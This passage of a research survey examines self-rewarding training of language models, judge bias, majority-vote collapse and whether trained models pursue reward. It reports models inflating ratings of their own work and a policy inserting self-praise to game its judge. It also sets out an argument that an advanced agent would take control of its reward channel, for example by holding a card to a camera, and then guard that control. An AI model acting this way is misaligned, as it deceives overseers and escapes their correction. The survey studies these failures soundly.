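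Later systems have had somewhat better results. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside a model that sets tasks and a model that solves them. The judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose steadily from 92.61% to 93.95%, with most of the gain coming from difficult comparisons. The main aim was to keep the judge suited to the latest solver, so holding its accuracy steady would have been enough. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes another approach, in which several models act as meta-judges and discard unreliable judgements. This raised precision on one benchmark of judges by more than 15%. But a panel does not help with biases that all its members share, which Silva and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

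### A theory of why self-rewarding works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to explain mathematically why such loops improve models instead of making them collapse. In their analysis, the reward for an answer y is the log-probability that the current model π_t assigns to it:

r(y) = log π_t(y).

If each round of training found the exact optimum, the next model would be

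π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β),

so every answer's probability is raised to a power and then rescaled to make the total 1. Probable answers become more probable at the expense of the rest. Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 50%, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. With β = 1, the first answer rises to 66% after one round and 87% after two, while the right answer falls to 24% and then 11%.

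Fu and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty by its condition number,

κ = E[1/π(y*)],

where y* is the model's most probable answer to a prompt and the average runs over prompts. If the favourite answer always has a probability of 50%, κ is 2. It can be far larger for long answers. A model that is 90% sure of each token gives a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, which makes κ about 38,000.

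Their first theorem shows that a single round can fail. In the hardest cases, the updated model still gives its favourite answer a probability of 50% or less on a share of prompts that is at least about

√(κ₀ log|Π| / n),

where κ₀ is the condition number of the starting model, n is the number of training pairs, and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from.

The main theorem covers T rounds. It limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, that share is at most

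(1 / γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The set of available models includes the one that the exact update would produce.
- Every model in the sequence gives its favourite answer a probability of at least c on every prompt, where c is above zero.
- The log-probabilities of the favourite and the runner-up always differ by at least γ, which is also above zero.
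- The penalty for moving away from the previous model is weak, with β no larger than about 1/√n.

The second term in the brackets contains κ₀ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model, but their definitions weaken this conclusion considerably. The minimum c covers the starting model too, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the second term is never larger than the first. Extra rounds can therefore reduce the bound by at most half. If the starting model has very low confidence, c is tiny, and the first term stays large however long training continues.

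The theorem also doesn't guarantee that answers are correct. It guarantees only that the model becomes confident in whichever answer it ends up preferring, and in the example above that answer is wrong. Majority-vote rewards have a similar problem.

Log-probability is also a poor stand-in for a judge that reads an answer under a rubric. Such a judge can notice a mistake in an answer that the model was very likely to write. Each additional token usually lowers an answer's log-probability, while the judge of Yuan and colleagues seems to have favoured longer answers. The theory avoids this difference by assuming that all answers have the same length. It also leaves out the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues selected with human rankings. The theory fits methods that directly reward a model's confidence, such as the self-certainty reward of Zhao and colleagues, much better than it fits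 the self-rewarding loop it was meant to explain.

### Leniency towards one's own work

Log-probability and verbal judgement are somewhat related, though. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on self-preference, the tendency of language models to favour their own writing. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that models give higher scores to text they find more predictable, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) showed that GPT-4 can recognise its own writing and linked this ability to self-preference. Other researchers found that models also favour text from related models.

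Self-preference isn't always a mistake, because a strong model's own answer may be better. Khullar and colleagues therefore kept the work the same and changed only how it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the model saw the work in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other formats, the work appeared as something the model had just written, and the model rated it in the same reply or in its next one. The researchers tested ten models on tasks including judging code, spotting security risks and deciding whether an action on a computer was safe.

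In the coding task, the models wrote patches (proposed changes to a program), and software tests established which ones worked. The probability that a working patch got a higher rating than a faulty one was 0.99 in the baseline. It fell to 0.92 when a model rated its own patch in its next reply, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply. The ratings of faulty patches rose most.

A developer could easily miss this. When the researchers used the same formats with fixed patches from another source, the figure was again 0.99. Tests of judges often use fixed examples like these, which would make this judge look much more reliable than it is on its own live work.

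Some shifts were extreme. In a simulation where an assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when it had just sent the email itself. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

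Telling a model that it had written the work made little difference to its rating, typically less than half a point out of 10. The bias came from where the work appeared in the conversation. At least for the short tasks that Khullar and colleagues tested, developers can remedy the bias by copying the work into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. They may be tempted to ask in the original conversation instead, because the computer can then reuse its earlier processing.

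The self-rewarding loop already uses the safer format, in which the judge gets each answer in a fresh prompt. Africa and Ting's models graded their work in the same reply that contained it, which is the most biased format. The same bias may help explain why Shao and colleagues' model missed mistakes in its own proofs.

### Answers that become more convincing

A fresh prompt does not help if the judge can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems in a loop much like Yuan and colleagues'. Each model wrote answers, accepted or rejected them without seeing the correct solution, and learned from the resulting pairs with DPO. Zhou checked the answers against the correct solutions but did not use the results in training.

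With the four-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

To check whether this happened because the judge had become more lenient, Zhou froze the original judge and had it score the new answers. On a sample of problems, it accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. Much of the change was therefore in the answers, which had become more persuasive to the judge. They were also shorter on average, so padding does not explain the result. Judges from other model families accepted more wrong answers too. Even when three judges from different families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

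In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted and kept everything else the same. The gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so the problem had come from the judge's reward rather than the training method.

The possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is its accuracy, t is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

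acceptance rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

Before training, the acceptance rate was 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65, or about 0.72. As with grade inflation, the gap between acceptance and accuracy can be at most 1 − a, where a is accuracy. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. When the model could reason first, it answered correctly about 84% of the time, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points.

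The best remedy was to have the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to assess. This reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. Merely telling the judge to recompute the solution did not have this effect, apparently because the answer in front of it influenced its calculation. When the commit-first judge supplied the reward, the loop no longer produced convincing errors. But this judge was far better at the task than the policy, whose reasoning Zhou had suppressed, and could solve about 93% of the problems the policy got wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most everyday requests.

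### Changing, frozen and anchored judges

Zhou's frozen-judge test shows that scores can inflate even without self-judging. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found the same inflation when policies trained against separate frozen judges. Within one model family, policies tended to exploit the weaker judges sooner.

A better frozen judge can help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning exploited them severely. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first also reached nearly the highest possible reward, but a stronger outside language model scored them higher as well. Zhou found that persuasive errors can transfer between judges, so some of this apparent improvement may not be real.

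In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues recommend updating the judge and the policy together, because a frozen judge can lose accuracy as the policy changes. They warn that the two may still settle on a new, less obvious form of cheating. They also cite evidence that a judge trained only on its own signals, without human preference data, often fails to become reliable. *Reward Engine* (2026) combines updating and freezing. Before use, it tests a reward function on counterexamples, repairs it, and checks that the repairs have not broken earlier cases. It then freezes the function while the agent relies on it.

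A third arrangement keeps the self-judge but corrects it with tasks whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this arrangement to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the model with tests and known answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. For tasks without a reliable check, such as creative writing or, according to the Kimi website, writing a research report, K2 ranked its own responses by comparing them in pairs.

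The critic followed several rubrics, including one set designed to prevent reward hacking and others written by people for particular kinds of request. It learned to judge from preference data before reinforcement learning began, and Moonshot then kept updating it with K2's latest attempts at the checkable tasks. The critic therefore changed along with the policy, but these updates continued to correct it using outside results.

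| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge changes with the policy | It can adapt to new kinds of answers | Its standards can drift, and it may share the policy's mistakes |
| Frozen judge | Its standards stay the same | The policy can learn which wrong answers it accepts |
| Self-judge anchored to checkable tasks | Outside results correct it during training | Skill at judging checkable tasks may not carry over to other tasks |

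Anchoring seems the most promising of the three for a model that judges its own work, but the evidence for it is indirect. In July 2025, K2 was the highest-ranked open model on LMSYS Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. That ranking reflects the whole training process, so it doesn't show how much the anchored critic contributed. Being able to tell whether a proof is correct also may not help a critic much in noticing that an essay flatters the reader.

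### A policy that praises itself

Even a judge outside the policy reads text that the policy wrote, and that text can include a recommendation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that simulate computer environments by predicting what a terminal, website or app would show after a command or click. During reinforcement learning, a language-model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

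The policy learned to put praise for itself into its predictions, for example by having the simulated computer report "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the simulation more accurate, and because the judge stayed the same, this is reward gaming.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a close parallel in a system that rewrites prompts to improve an agent's scores. The system surrounded every explanation with stock phrases that were full of words the judge scored highly but added no content. The same judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set its developers used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set.

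The Qwen team used three remedies:

- For some of the training data, a program checked the prediction and returned a simple pass or fail. The team combined the judge's scores and these checks in a ratio of 9 to 1.
- The judge's instructions separated content with one correct value from content that could reasonably vary. The judge had to compare the first kind with the real output exactly, so praise there earned nothing.
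- The program extracted only the marked prediction and sent that to the judge, so the judge never saw any praise in the policy's reasoning.

The team reports that these measures were effective. The program's checks probably would not have been enough on their own. If the ratio of 9 to 1 means that the judge's score makes up 90% of each reward, praise that raises this score from 15 to 20 out of 25 adds 4.5 points to the reward. Passing the check, which is also scored out of 25, adds only 2.5. Exact comparison removes the benefit of praise entirely, but only where the judge has a real output to compare with.

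## Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer

Praise in an answer can sway a judge, but it has no effect on a program that only counts how many answers agree. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used such a program to train language models on problems without known answers. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same problems that later test it. For each problem, a round of training goes as follows:

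1. The model writes 64 responses, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The program treats the most common answer as if it were correct.
3. Each response with that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0.
4. The learning algorithm updates the model on 32 of the responses.

The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward for the problem from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The updated model then generates the answers for the next round's majority vote.

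The table shows the percentage of correct responses before and after training. The first three benchmarks are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
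| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with its own majority answer improved its MATH-500 score almost as much as training it on the true answers. Training on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so it hadn't merely memorised its majority answers.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with voting. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have hit the limit before it reached an answer. Other researchers have found that even random rewards improve some models.

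### Three votes on two answers

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out exactly what this reward does in a very small case. A problem has two possible answers, the model gives the right one with probability p, and three responses vote. The majority is right if all three responses are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 0.6, the majority of three votes is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. If p is 0.4, the probability is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. Voting makes a model that is usually right more reliable and a model that is usually wrong less reliable. More votes strengthen both effects. With 64 votes, the majority is right about 95% of the time when p is 0.6 and about 5% of the time when p is 0.4.

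A right response earns the reward if at least one of the other two is also right, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². A wrong response earns it with probability 1 − p². The difference is 2p − 1. Let z = log[p/(1 − p)], which is zero when the model has no preference and grows as it favours the right answer. Apart from the size of the step, a simple policy-gradient update changes z on average by

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

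| Chance of a right response | Majority is right | Reward for a right response | Reward for a wrong response | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 0.99 | 0.19 | +0.072 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 0.84 | 0.64 | +0.048 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 0.64 | 0.84 | −0.048 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.19 | 0.99 | −0.072 |

Training therefore pushes the model towards the answer it already favours on each problem. If training on one problem did not affect the others, the final accuracy would be the share of problems on which the model initially favoured the right answer. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on 70 problems out of 100, and a 40% chance on the other 30, where it favours a wrong answer. Training would raise its accuracy from 54% to 70%. If the numbers of problems were swapped, its accuracy would fall from 46% to 30%.

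Rewarding the majority answer can help a model that is usually wrong, because when a problem has many possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common. Only 12.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to the AIME problems were right before training, but its most common answer was right on 37% of the problems. Its accuracy after training was 40.2%, so most of the gain could have come from learning to give its initial most common answer more consistently. That can't explain everything, because on AMC a smaller model finished more than 20 percentage points above the accuracy of its initial majority votes. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so what it learned on some of them probably helped it with others.

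Zuo and colleagues offer "lucky hits" as another explanation for the AIME result. Even when the majority answer is wrong, most of the wrong responses differ from it and rightly get a reward of 0. As a result, 92% of the rewards were correct at the start of training, although only 37% of the majority answers were.

This figure overstates the quality of the rewards. Suppose that two of ten responses share a wrong answer, one response is right, and the other seven give seven different wrong answers. Seven of the ten rewards are then correct, but the only positive rewards go to the shared wrong answer, so the update still reinforces that answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from one round to the next in this way.

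### A score the model does not choose

A model trained on majority votes is rewarded for agreeing with the answer it gives most often, so its reward depends on what it already tends to answer. Training can therefore change which answers are rewarded, even though the program that counts the votes stays the same and the model, unlike Africa and Ting's self-grading models, never outputs a score.

With three votes, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p), which is the same for p and 1 − p. The table shows two problems from the start of training to the end.

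| | Usually right at first | Usually wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.76 → 1 | 0.76 → 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 → 1 | 0.40 → 0 |
| Reward minus accuracy | 0.16 → 0 | 0.36 → 1 |

The last row is the counterpart of grade inflation. The reward curve is the same for both problems, so an engineer who watches only the reward can't see that the model now always gets one right and always gets the other wrong.

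Unlike a self-assigned grade, a majority reward can rise only if the model's answers change. Training on it can therefore teach the model something useful, but it can also make the model stop giving a right answer that it used to give some of the time.

Rewards for confidence, such as Zhao and colleagues' self-certainty score, have a similar effect. In a systematic comparison that Ding cites, He and colleagues (2026) found that rewards computed from the model itself sharpen its initial preferences.

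### The collapse proposition

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the proposition that if training maximises the majority reward, the probability of the model's most probable answer to a problem converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up earning full reward for it.

The proof looks at how one small step changes log π(y*). Only y* earns a reward, so the step adds roughly

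η π(y*) ‖∇log π(y*)‖²,

where η is the learning rate. This amount is never negative, so log π(y*) keeps rising. It can't exceed 0, and the researchers conclude that it converges to 0, which means a probability of 1.

The last step needs more support. A rising sequence with an upper bound must converge, but it could converge to a value below that bound. This is easy to rule out in the paper's setting, where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, because the updates there shrink to zero only as the probability approaches 1.

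The other simplifications matter more. The proof assumes that the most probable answer wins every vote, but an answer with a 60% chance loses about 35% of votes among three responses. On an uncertain problem, a run of unlucky votes could therefore train the model toward the less probable answer. The proof also leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model and treats each problem separately.

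The proposed remedy, CoVo, looks at the reasoning as well as the final answer. The model writes 16 responses to a problem, and a program splits each one into steps. After each step, the program measures how probable the model finds each of the final answers that the responses reached. It then computes two quantities:

- Consistency is the share of steps after which the response's own final answer is the most probable candidate.
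- Volatility shows how late in the response another candidate was still ahead, as a fraction of its length.

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correct responses averaged 0.82 in consistency and 0.31 in volatility, while incorrect ones averaged 0.24 and 0.82. CoVo rewards high consistency and low volatility, averaged over all responses with the same final answer. It adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning so that the model keeps exploring.

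Zhang and colleagues report that CoVo's rewards stayed accurate during training more reliably than majority votes did. After training, though, CoVo beat test-time reinforcement learning on MATH-500 by only one or two problems out of 500, scoring 68.2% to 67.8% with one model and 51.2% to 51.0% with another. CoVo still computes its reward from the model's own probabilities, so if a misconception steadily leads the model to the same wrong answer, its reasoning will look consistent.

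### How much exploration prevents collapse

Another approach is to reward variety. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate which exploration terms keep a model from settling on one answer, and how strong those terms must be. Their analysis treats one problem at a time.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, changes only how fast it collapses. A term that pulls the model towards giving all n answers equally often does work if it is strong enough. When the reward is the probability that another response agrees, the strength c of the pull has two thresholds:

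- Below 1/n, training nearly always ends with one dominant answer, the one that was most probable at the start.
- Above n/[4(n − 1)], the model ends up giving all the answers equally often, which is useless for solving the problem.

Between the thresholds, the outcome depends on how concentrated the model's answers were initially. For ten answers, the thresholds are 0.1 and about 0.28. With the majority reward and groups of 16 responses, they rise to 0.363 and 0.766, so a strength that works for one reward can fail for the other.

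A bonus for rare answers is easier to work out. If N of the G responses in a group share an answer, each of them gets an extra c log(G/N). Suppose that seven of eight responses agree. Each of the seven earns 1 + c log(8/7), and the odd one out earns c log 8. The odd response earns more if c log 7 > 1, or c > 0.514. In general, the threshold near collapse is

c > 1/log(G − 1).

This holds if the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When seven of eight responses agree, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples the effect of the majority reward. A bonus added afterwards isn't scaled up, so it has to be about three times as strong, at 1.55. For a model that still gives many different answers, the bonus needs a strength of about 1.38.

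Hwang and Hwang tested this with a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on 128 problems from MATH-500. They chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of the responses that had an answer gave the same one.

| | Collapsed problems | Single response is right | At least one of 32 responses is right |
|---|---|---|---|
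| Majority reward only | 66–79% | 48.1% | 56.1% |
| With a bonus of 0.6 before the division | 0–2% | 36.5% | 71.0% |

When the same bonus was applied after the division, 62% to 77% of the problems collapsed. The measured thresholds were between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus applied before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one applied after it, which fits the predictions.

The bonus prevented collapse, but the model trained with it barely improved on its accuracy before training, when 35.4% of single responses were correct. The model trained without the bonus reached 48.1%, close to the 50% expected if it had switched to always giving the answer it gave most often to each problem before training.

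Variety is useful because another program may be able to pick out the right answer from the responses. When a separate reward model chose the best of 32 responses, its choice was right 56.9% of the time for the model trained with the bonus and 52.6% for the model trained without it. The figure for the untrained model was 60.3%, so someone with such a reward model would have done better not to train on these problems at all.

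Hwang and Hwang also prove that an exploration term that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities in this model. Such a term can keep a right answer available but can't move it ahead of a more popular wrong one. Doing that requires information that distinguishes the answers, which *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gets by checking them with an external tool. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict consensus criteria and marks some other answers as wrong. This avoids learning from weak majorities, but strong majorities can also be wrong.

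*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the field still lacks a formal account of when to trust the majority vote.

### Why more problems can make collapse worse

Ding reports that He and colleagues found training stable with up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Other researchers saw models give the same answer to every problem. Treating problems separately doesn't explain this, because if training only moved the model towards its most common answer to each problem, different problems would keep different answers.

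Ding's explanation is that problems affect one another through shared weights. In a simple model with N problems and two possible answers, "+" and "−", the preference on problem i is

z_i = u_i + λv.

Here u_i belongs to problem i alone, and v is a shared tendency, such as a liking for a particular number. The coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each problem. The average change in z_i at each update is

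η[F(z_i)/N + λ²⟨F⟩],

where η is the step size, F is the update from the three-vote calculation with p now the probability of "+", and ⟨F⟩ is its average over all problems.

If the model has a 60% probability of answering "+" on one problem and 40% on another, their effects on the shared tendency are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If random variation raises these probabilities to 65% and 45%, the effects become about +0.068 and −0.025, so the shared tendency moves further towards "+". The same shift in z takes two problems on which the model is confident from 90% and 10% to about 92% and 12%. Their effects are then +0.062 and −0.080, which pushes the tendency back. A shared shift grows as long as the probability of "+" is between about 21% and 79% on most problems.

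The number of problems matters because of the factor 1/N. Each problem gets only its own share of the training signal, so a larger set takes longer to leave the undecided range. The shared tendency collects the signal from every problem and grows at a rate that does not depend on N. With more problems, it has more time to grow before they settle. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

N_c = log(1/δ) / (λ² log[F*/F(a)]),

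where δ is the size of the initial chance shift, a is the model's initial confidence measured in units of z, and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value that F can take.

In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of about 62% for each favourite answer, the critical size was about 536 problems. The favourite was right on 80% of the problems at the start. Accuracy stayed near 80% below the critical size, but above it the model converged on one answer for all the problems, and accuracy fell to 50% while the reward approached 1. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical size from 5,750 problems to 60. Models that started outside the undecided range never collapsed.

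Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. One version was designed to cancel any shared push towards one answer, and it never collapsed. When Ding restored a shared push, collapse returned and became more frequent as the push got stronger. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the experiment changed the suspected cause directly.

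The formula is less reliable as a forecast. Predictions based on the initial network agreed with the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One confident network that should have been safe according to the formula collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the results of He and colleagues.

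A bonus for giving both answers equally often across the whole set stopped the Transformers from repeating one answer. Their accuracy still fell to chance, because they learned another shared pattern unrelated to the sums.

### Filtering the tasks or grounding the reward

In self-play, a model also writes its own problems, so a bad reward can spoil the training data as well as the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to bring in outside information: a filter that controls which problems enter the training set, and a grounded reward that checks answers against the truth.

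Qwen3-4B-Base served in two roles. As proposer, it wrote a short Python program and an input. As solver, it wrote 16 predictions of what the program would print. The solver's reward was either grounded, meaning based on comparison with the real output, or equal to the share of the 16 predictions that agreed. The proposer received a higher reward for problems the solver got wrong, judged against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. A filter accepted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

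The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. The untrained model's accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language.

| Filter | Proposer's standard | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Tiny-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
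| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Rewarding the solver for agreeing with its own majority answer worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers when the filter was on, but every Python run collapsed without it. In the unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement, the solver's answers converged whether or not they were right, and the gap between reward and accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. In those that rewarded correct answers, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so the solver could learn little from the "correct" output.

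Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than grounding the reward. This is right for their Python task but too strong as a general rule. In the tiny language, where no output is ambiguous, solvers trained without the filter stayed near their starting accuracy when the reward was grounded, but fell well below it when they were rewarded for agreement. The filter is also a form of grounding, since it runs each program to establish that the question has an answer, though it doesn't check the solver's answer.

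Grounding only the proposer can speed up the failure. Without the filter, a Python solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used real outputs. The researchers attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner problems, on which the solver's answers could agree more quickly. In the tiny language, however, the same combination ended at 38% accuracy, compared with 18% for the ungrounded one, so the harm may be limited to a faster collapse.

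Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the invalid programs through the filter in runs where neither role had a grounded reward. Admitting 5% of them raised the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test barely moved, from 67.4% to 66.8%. As the fraction admitted rose from 20% to 40%, accuracy on the Python test fell from 65.1% to 0.4%. At 40%, accuracy on a broader test that included other kinds of tasks was still 32.9%, slightly above its starting level, so that test alone would not have revealed the collapse.

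Starting with a strict filter did not make a later leak safe. After 150 steps without any invalid programs, the researchers introduced a 5% leak. The model remained about as accurate as the strictly filtered one until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strictly filtered model.

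## Whether trained models pursue reward

When Llama learned to give its summaries full marks, it may have learned only a habit of giving high grades, or it may have learned to work out what earns reward and do that. The training results fit both explanations. A new situation would distinguish them, because a model with only the habit would still give high grades, while a model that pursues reward would look for whatever earns reward there, which might include changing the scoring process.

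### The case that an advanced agent would intervene

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that must learn its goal from its observations. In the paper's main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that rates how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number from the camera's image and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't change how the box calculates the number.

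Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward is the number that reaches the camera. The agent can test this by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent receives 1, the camera hypothesis is right. The designers can't correct this conclusion by sending a low reward afterwards, because that reward also arrives through the camera and fits the same hypothesis.

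The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about the world, so the camera hypothesis will occur to it.
- It plans rationally and understands what it can gain from an experiment.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer.
- The experiment is cheap.
- An agent with enough possible actions probably has some way to take control of its reward.
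- It can probably beat less capable opponents who try to stop it.

The agent needs little suspicion to make the test worthwhile. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.6 per step for 100 steps and loses at most one step's reward by running the test. If the camera hypothesis is right, it gains 0.4 on each of the other 99 steps, or 39.6 in total. The test is therefore worth trying once the agent gives that hypothesis a probability above 0.6/39.6, about 1.5%. With the same average reward, an agent in Ring and Orseau's calculation had to be more than 71% sure the delusion box existed before the calculation guaranteed that it would use the box. That agent was choosing between permanent plans, which risk much more than a short test.

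An agent that has taken control of its reward also has a reason to keep that control, and might use a lot of resources to guard against interference. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. The paper discusses possible remedies, such as short-sighted agents and agents that imitate people, and raises concerns about each.

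### Turner's reply

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in the same year that a trained policy need not end up pursuing reward. His argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which use reward only to set how strongly each update reinforces what the policy just did. The policy may never observe the reward, and nothing in the update gives it the goal of getting more.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes in its network that led to the success, such as recognising litter and moving towards it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates. But training has not strengthened any process that aims at the button, so this knowledge alone gives the robot no reason to press it. If the robot's decisions aim at a clean floor, it even has a reason to avoid the button, just as idealised agents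 have a reason to protect their goals.

Turner also answers two common arguments for the opposite view. One relies on theorems that certain learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume that the agent explores thoroughly, but a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The other argument is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce policies that seek reward. But if a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet they mostly pursue other things.

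Turner's claim is only about primary motives. A policy might place some weight on reward without being a "reward optimiser", which reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

The argument was weakest for language models, as Turner later acknowledged. In the original account, a policy has no concept of reward early in training, so there are no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. If it sometimes reasons about what a grader will score highly, and scores better as a result, training can reinforce that reasoning. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

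### Where the arguments conflict

Much of the disagreement is about which kind of agent to analyse. Cohen and colleagues start with an agent that chooses actions based on the reward it predicts they will bring. Turner accepts that AIXI, which is defined that way, would take control of its reward, but doubts that training produces anything like AIXI.

Cohen and colleagues and Turner also disagree about exploration and bias. Cohen and colleagues' agent deliberately covers the camera because it recognizes that the experiment might be valuable. Turner's robot would try this only if earlier training had given it some tendency to do so. Cohen and colleagues also assume no strong bias towards the intended goal, whereas Turner expects training to create one because it mostly strengthens processes related to the task.

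Neither argument establishes what happens in a system that combines both kinds of learning. An agent that plans with a learned model of what earns reward is closer to the agent Cohen and colleagues describe, even if its designers built it around a policy trained the way Turner describes. Researchers have to determine by experiment whether current language models pursue reward.

### Doing the right thing for the grader

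Behaviour alone is poor evidence of whether a model pursues reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn reward and acts on it, from reward hacking, in which it earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. An agent that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a video game is reward hacking, but it has no concept of reward to seek. A coding model can also seek reward while behaving as intended, for example by deciding not to hardcode the answers to its tests because a grader would probably notice.

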